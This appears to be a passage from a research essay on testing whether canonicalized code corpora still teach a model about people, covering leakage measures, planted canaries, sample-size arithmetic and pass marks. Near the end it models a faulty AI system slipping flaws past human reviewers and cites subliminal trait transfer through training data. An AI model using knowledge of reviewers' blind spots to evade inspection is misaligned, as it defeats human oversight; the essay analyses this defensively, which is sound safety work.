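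For example, a recovery model that names the twelve compiled instructions of a greatest common divisor function `gcd` has recognised Euclid's method, which is a fact about mathematics. To restore the original name, `hcf` (highest common factor), it would need some clue about where the programmer went to school. An exact-match test would count `gcd` as a failure, and a test that accepts any name with the same meaning would count it as a success, but neither result would be much evidence of what the corpus teaches about people. Names such as `overtime_hours` or `bedtime` would be more informative, particularly in programs that contain no text explaining them.

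## Choosing a measure and a pass mark

Before training on a canonicalized corpus, a developer has to choose a test and decide what result to accept. Privacy researchers developed most existing measures to protect individual authors, but a no-model-of-humans design has to hide information about people in general.

### Six measures compared

In this table, "attacker" means the classifier, probe or model used in the test. Transfer gain is the advantage that training on the corpus gives a model when it later learns about people.

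| Measure | Addresses people in general? | Pools clues over the corpus? | Depends on the attacker? | Computable today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship accuracy | No | Only if the test groups files by author | Yes | Yes, if the authors are known |
| k-uncertainty | No | No | Yes, even on how it spreads its confidence | Yes |
| Min-entropy leakage | Only if the secret is a fact about people | No, as usually applied | Not by definition, but every estimate does | Only as a minimum |
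| Trait prediction | Partly, as differences between groups | No, it judges one program at a time | Yes | Yes, but reliable labels are scarce |
| Probe description length | Partly, for facts with labels | Yes, through the model's training | Yes, on both model and probe | Yes, at the cost of training a model |
| Transfer gain | Yes | Yes | Yes, and on the questions and reference corpus | In principle, but nobody has published a result for canonicalized code |

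Transfer gain fits the purpose best, so it should determine whether a corpus passes. It is the only one of the six measures that can detect habits shared by every programmer without needing a label for each habit. However, it takes a lot of compute and does not show where the information came from. Probes can help locate the source because they test for one fact at a time. Trait predictors can check specific concerns, such as whether code reveals its author's region.

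Both the transfer test and the probes should test for the same knowledge in several ways, because one kind of question can miss knowledge that another reveals. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained language models on text that included invented chat logs, in which each username had a particular persona. The models did little better than guessing when they had to match a username to one of ten personas, but when they had to match a persona to one of ten usernames, the best model was right 34% of the time for chats that appeared 64 times in training.

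### The case for a simpler test

A developer could instead use only an authorship classifier retrained on canonicalized code. Its labels are facts about who wrote what, it takes far less computing than training two language models, and outsiders can repeat it. A transfer test involves many more choices, including the reference corpus, the starting weights and the questions, and a developer who wants a pass could adjust them until the corpus passes. The retrained classifiers described earlier still beat chance on every form of canonicalized code they were tested on, so building a transfer test may not be worthwhile until some corpus passes the classifier test.

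This is a good argument for running the authorship test first. But passing it is not enough, as the earlier example of a single-author corpus shows. A developer who relied on the test alone might also improve the score by discarding code by the most distinctive programmers, which would leave the habits that everyone shares untouched.

### Calibrating the tests with planted signals

The planted clues described earlier for classifiers can also calibrate a whole set of tests. The developer plants a human-like regularity of known strength in the corpus, this time before canonicalization, then checks whether the tests detect it.

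Many programs contain pairs of statements that could go in either order, such as two lines that assign numbers to unrelated variables. A researcher could randomize the order within each pair throughout the corpus, which removes any real ordering habit, and then make several copies. One copy stays as a control, and in the others the line with the smaller number comes first in 51%, 55% or 70% of pairs. The researcher runs each copy through the canonicalizer and all the tests, then repeats the procedure with new shuffles. The weakest habit that the tests detect in at least 80% of the repeats is their detection limit for habits of this kind.

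If the tests miss even the 70% habit, either the canonicalizer removed it or the tests are too weak. Planting the same habit after canonicalization shows which, because the canonicalizer can't remove it then.

Researchers who study memorization and privacy use a similar method. They plant "canaries", made-up items whose traces they can look for later. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) added 3,000 canaries to a collection of company emails, each between 1 and 30 times, and held out another 3,000 from the same source as controls. They fine-tuned a language model on the mixture and had it write 100,000 new emails. They then fine-tuned a second model on the new emails alone and checked whether it gave the planted canaries a higher probability than the controls.

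This test was much more sensitive than one based on counts of word pairs. A canary can slightly shift the wording of many emails without appearing in any of them, and the second model can add up these shifts. A corpus test could work the same way, with the canonicalizer in place of the model that wrote the emails. Mitchell and colleagues warn that low measured leakage is necessary but often not sufficient for calling a model private.

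The detection limit depends on the test. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned passages to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data. Together, the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller of two corpora, which had 100 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model assigned measurably higher probability to Wikipedia passages that appeared four times, but a test of whether it could recite the text showed a difference only at 16 copies or more.

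The limit also depends on the model. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers 1 to 50 times and tried to extract them. Two of their four models revealed at least half of the items planted ten times. The third model reached that level only at 50 repetitions, and the fourth never did. A developer who calibrates the tests on one model therefore cannot assume that the limit applies to another.

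A canary is a rare item that a model has to memorize, while a human habit is a slight tendency across many files. When Noor and colleagues trained with differential privacy at ε = 5, they extracted nothing from any of the four models, even at 50 repetitions. Such training could pass a canary test and still let a model learn what most programmers do. Wei and colleagues found that models memorized the same insertions less well in a larger corpus, but adding more human code does not dilute a human habit, because the new files contain it too. A planted habit should therefore affect a fixed share of the files rather than a fixed number.

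Owners of code datasets sometimes plant a watermark by rewriting programs, without changing what they do, so that two unusual choices tend to occur together. A model trained on the data learns this link, and the owner can test for it. *DeCoMa* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduced code to templates and searched for pairs that occurred together suspiciously often. It detected the watermarks in all 14 test scenarios and still worked when only 0.1% of the samples carried one. Two older methods that looked for unusual activations in a trained model could not separate marked from unmarked code. Unlike a probe, those methods had no labels, but the result is still a reason to calibrate simple counts alongside tests of trained models.

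Signals should also vary in depth. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) concludes that behaviour-preserving obfuscation can defeat watermarks based on short token sequences. If a developer planted only such surface patterns, their disappearance would not show whether deeper information remained. The developer should therefore plant some signals in a program's structure and others in its behaviour. For example, the developer could add scheduling programs that follow an invented nine-day cycle, then test whether a trained model predicts that cycle in new programs.

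Planting many signals in one corpus saves computing, but the signals may interfere with each other. Wei and colleagues trained separate models on each of three groups of insertions and got much the same results as when they trained on all three together. However, *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports that interference between canaries can weaken an audit based on a single training run, and that single-run audits remain less powerful than audits using several runs. Wei and colleagues compared whole groups, so their check could have missed interference between individual items. A careful calibration would repeat at least the weakest signals in separate runs.

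### How many test items are enough

Suppose a classifier for two equally common groups is right 51% of the time. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the classifier is only guessing (a one-sided 5% level). The number of independent test items needed is

n = ( (z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) )²

where p₀ is 0.50 and p₁ is 0.51. The values z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 cut off the top 5% and 20% of a normal distribution. This gives

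n = ( (0.8224 + 0.4207) / 0.01 )² ≈ 15,450

Halving the difference from chance roughly quadruples the number of test items needed to detect it. Detecting an accuracy of 55% takes about 620 items, 52% takes 3,860, and 50.1% takes 1.5 million. With 240 items, the size of Horlboge and colleagues' contest dataset, a two-class test would have 80% power only if the true accuracy were at least 58%.

These numbers hold only if the items are independent. If each person contributes m programs and results for the same person have correlation r, the researcher needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many. With ten programs each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 15,450 becomes about 29,000. Programs from the same project cause a similar problem. For this reason, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) grouped results by project in one of the statistical tests in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language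 Models for Code Comprehension*.

Running many tests also raises the number of items needed. Twenty tests at the 5% level would produce one false alarm on average, even on a clean corpus. Dividing the 5% among the twenty tests solves this but requires about 33,000 items per test.

A corpus should pass only if the upper confidence limit on the classifier's accuracy is below the pass mark. This is safer than passing a corpus whenever a test finds no significant leak, because smaller tests are less likely to detect one. Suppose the pass mark is 52%. A classifier that scores 50.5% on 15,450 independent items has an upper limit of about 51.2%, so the corpus passes. A classifier that scores exactly 50% on 240 items has an upper limit of 55.3%, so the corpus fails, although a significance test would have found no leak.

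### What the pass mark should depend on

A pass mark of zero would rule out every useful corpus, because canonicalization preserves what programs do, which reflects facts about humans. A low level of leakage can still serve the purpose of *Thoughts on Human Models*, provided somebody can say how low it must be. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that if human modelling is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all, but they frame their main worries in terms of mutual information, which is a matter of degree.

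The pass mark cannot depend on the number of bits alone, because some facts are more dangerous than others. Learning the length of the working week may take as many bits as learning which kinds of error reviewers tend to overlook, but only the second would help a faulty system get a bad design past its inspectors. Code is a good source of the second kind of knowledge, because a bug that stayed in released software for years is one that its reviewers missed.

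The pass mark should depend on what a capable system could do with the remaining information. A developer could choose tasks that test for harmful knowledge of people, such as predicting which of two flawed designs a reviewer will approve. To pass, the model trained on the canonicalized corpus should outperform the reference model on these tasks by no more than a margin set in advance.

The acceptable size of that margin depends on the surrounding safeguards. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of the flaws a faulty system tries to hide, and shut it down the first time they catch one. If the system must get five flaws past them in a row to cause serious harm, its chance of doing so is 1 in 100,000, assuming the outcomes are independent. If knowledge of people raises the miss rate to 11%, the chance becomes about 1 in 62,000, and at 50% it becomes 1 in 32. A developer with these safeguards might accept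 the first increase but not the second. If a single hidden flaw could cause a disaster, even a 10% miss rate would be too high, and no amount of cleaning the corpus would make the system safe.

The pass mark also has to allow for stronger learners. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, models with 8 billion parameters showed signs of memorization after fewer repetitions than models with 1 billion. A developer should run the tests at several model sizes to see how the results change, and leave a wider margin if the planned system is larger than any model tested.

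### Whether small residues matter

*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, provides some of the best-known evidence that small traces in data can matter. They gave a "teacher" language model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers also came to like owls, although a person inspecting the numbers would have found nothing about owls. The abstract, quoted in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga*, reports that this happened even after filtering removed references to the trait, and that code had the same effect.

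*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as fragile. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. In the paper's experiments with open models, the trait transferred best when this addition was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when all the weights were trained. Transfer also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50% of its answers when tested with the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training.

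This dispute has limited relevance to code written by people. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model, and human programmers share no base model with an AI system. The dispute would matter more if a language model rewrote the corpus and the developer then trained a system from the same base model, because the rewriting could pass on the model's own traits, including some it learned from people.

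A better reason to take small residues seriously is that training can combine weak clues from many files. *Connecting the Dots* reports that models sometimes did this even when they could not draw the same conclusion from examples in the prompt. A developer who pastes canonicalized files into a chatbot and asks what they reveal about people could therefore miss what a model would learn in training.

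Such fragments may not matter, because a system with no other information about people may never connect them with human life, as noted earlier for payroll code. If the system does have other information, for instance from user instructions, it will probably learn far more from that than from the residue in the code. Small residues therefore matter most for a system that has almost no other contact with people and has to make many inferences from a very large corpus. A no-model-of-humans design is meant to be such a system, so there is more reason to set a strict mark for it than for an ordinary coding assistant.

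### What stricter removal costs

Each further step of canonicalization may also remove something that helps a model learn to program. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) replaced the names in programs and asked language models to predict the programs' output. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on one set of programs and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another, although renaming does not affect the output. The models' summaries of whole classes scored 11 to 29 points lower. Summaries of contest programs, whose original names were mostly short and generic, changed much less. *CLARC* (2026) similarly reports a substantial drop in how well every model it tested could find code from a description.

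These results probably overstate how much replacing names hurts performance, because the models were trained on code with names. Testing with a fixed attacker overstates the protection for the same reason. Shen and colleagues measured part of this effect by fine-tuning DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B to summarize code and scoring its summaries by their overlap with human ones. The model scored 22.2 with the original names, 13.6 when only the test code had generic names, and 17.9 when the training code had them too, so retraining recovered about half of the loss. In a separate test, names mattered less when a model could infer the answer from nearby code.

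Much of the remaining loss may not matter for a no-model-of-humans design, which doesn't need to describe code the way a person would. But human-friendly code may be easier for a model to learn from. *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators* (2023) describes almost the opposite of canonicalization. A language model was used to give variables better names, split long programs into smaller functions and add plans in plain English. Fine-tuning on the restructured programs improved another model's performance by up to 30%. That model had already been trained on English, so the names and plans could help it in a way they might not help a model trained only on code.

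None of these experiments trained a model from scratch on canonicalized code, so how much programming ability such a model would lose is still unknown. Developers could measure the loss by training one model on each level of canonicalization, from renamed source to stripped machine code, and testing all of them on tasks that need no human language, such as predicting a program's output or repairing a function until it passes its tests. Running the transfer test on the same models would let developers compare how much knowledge of people and how much programming ability each level removes. If a stricter level lowers programming ability without reducing the transfer gain, the developer would do better to remove particular programs, such as payroll software, than to rewrite all the code more heavily.
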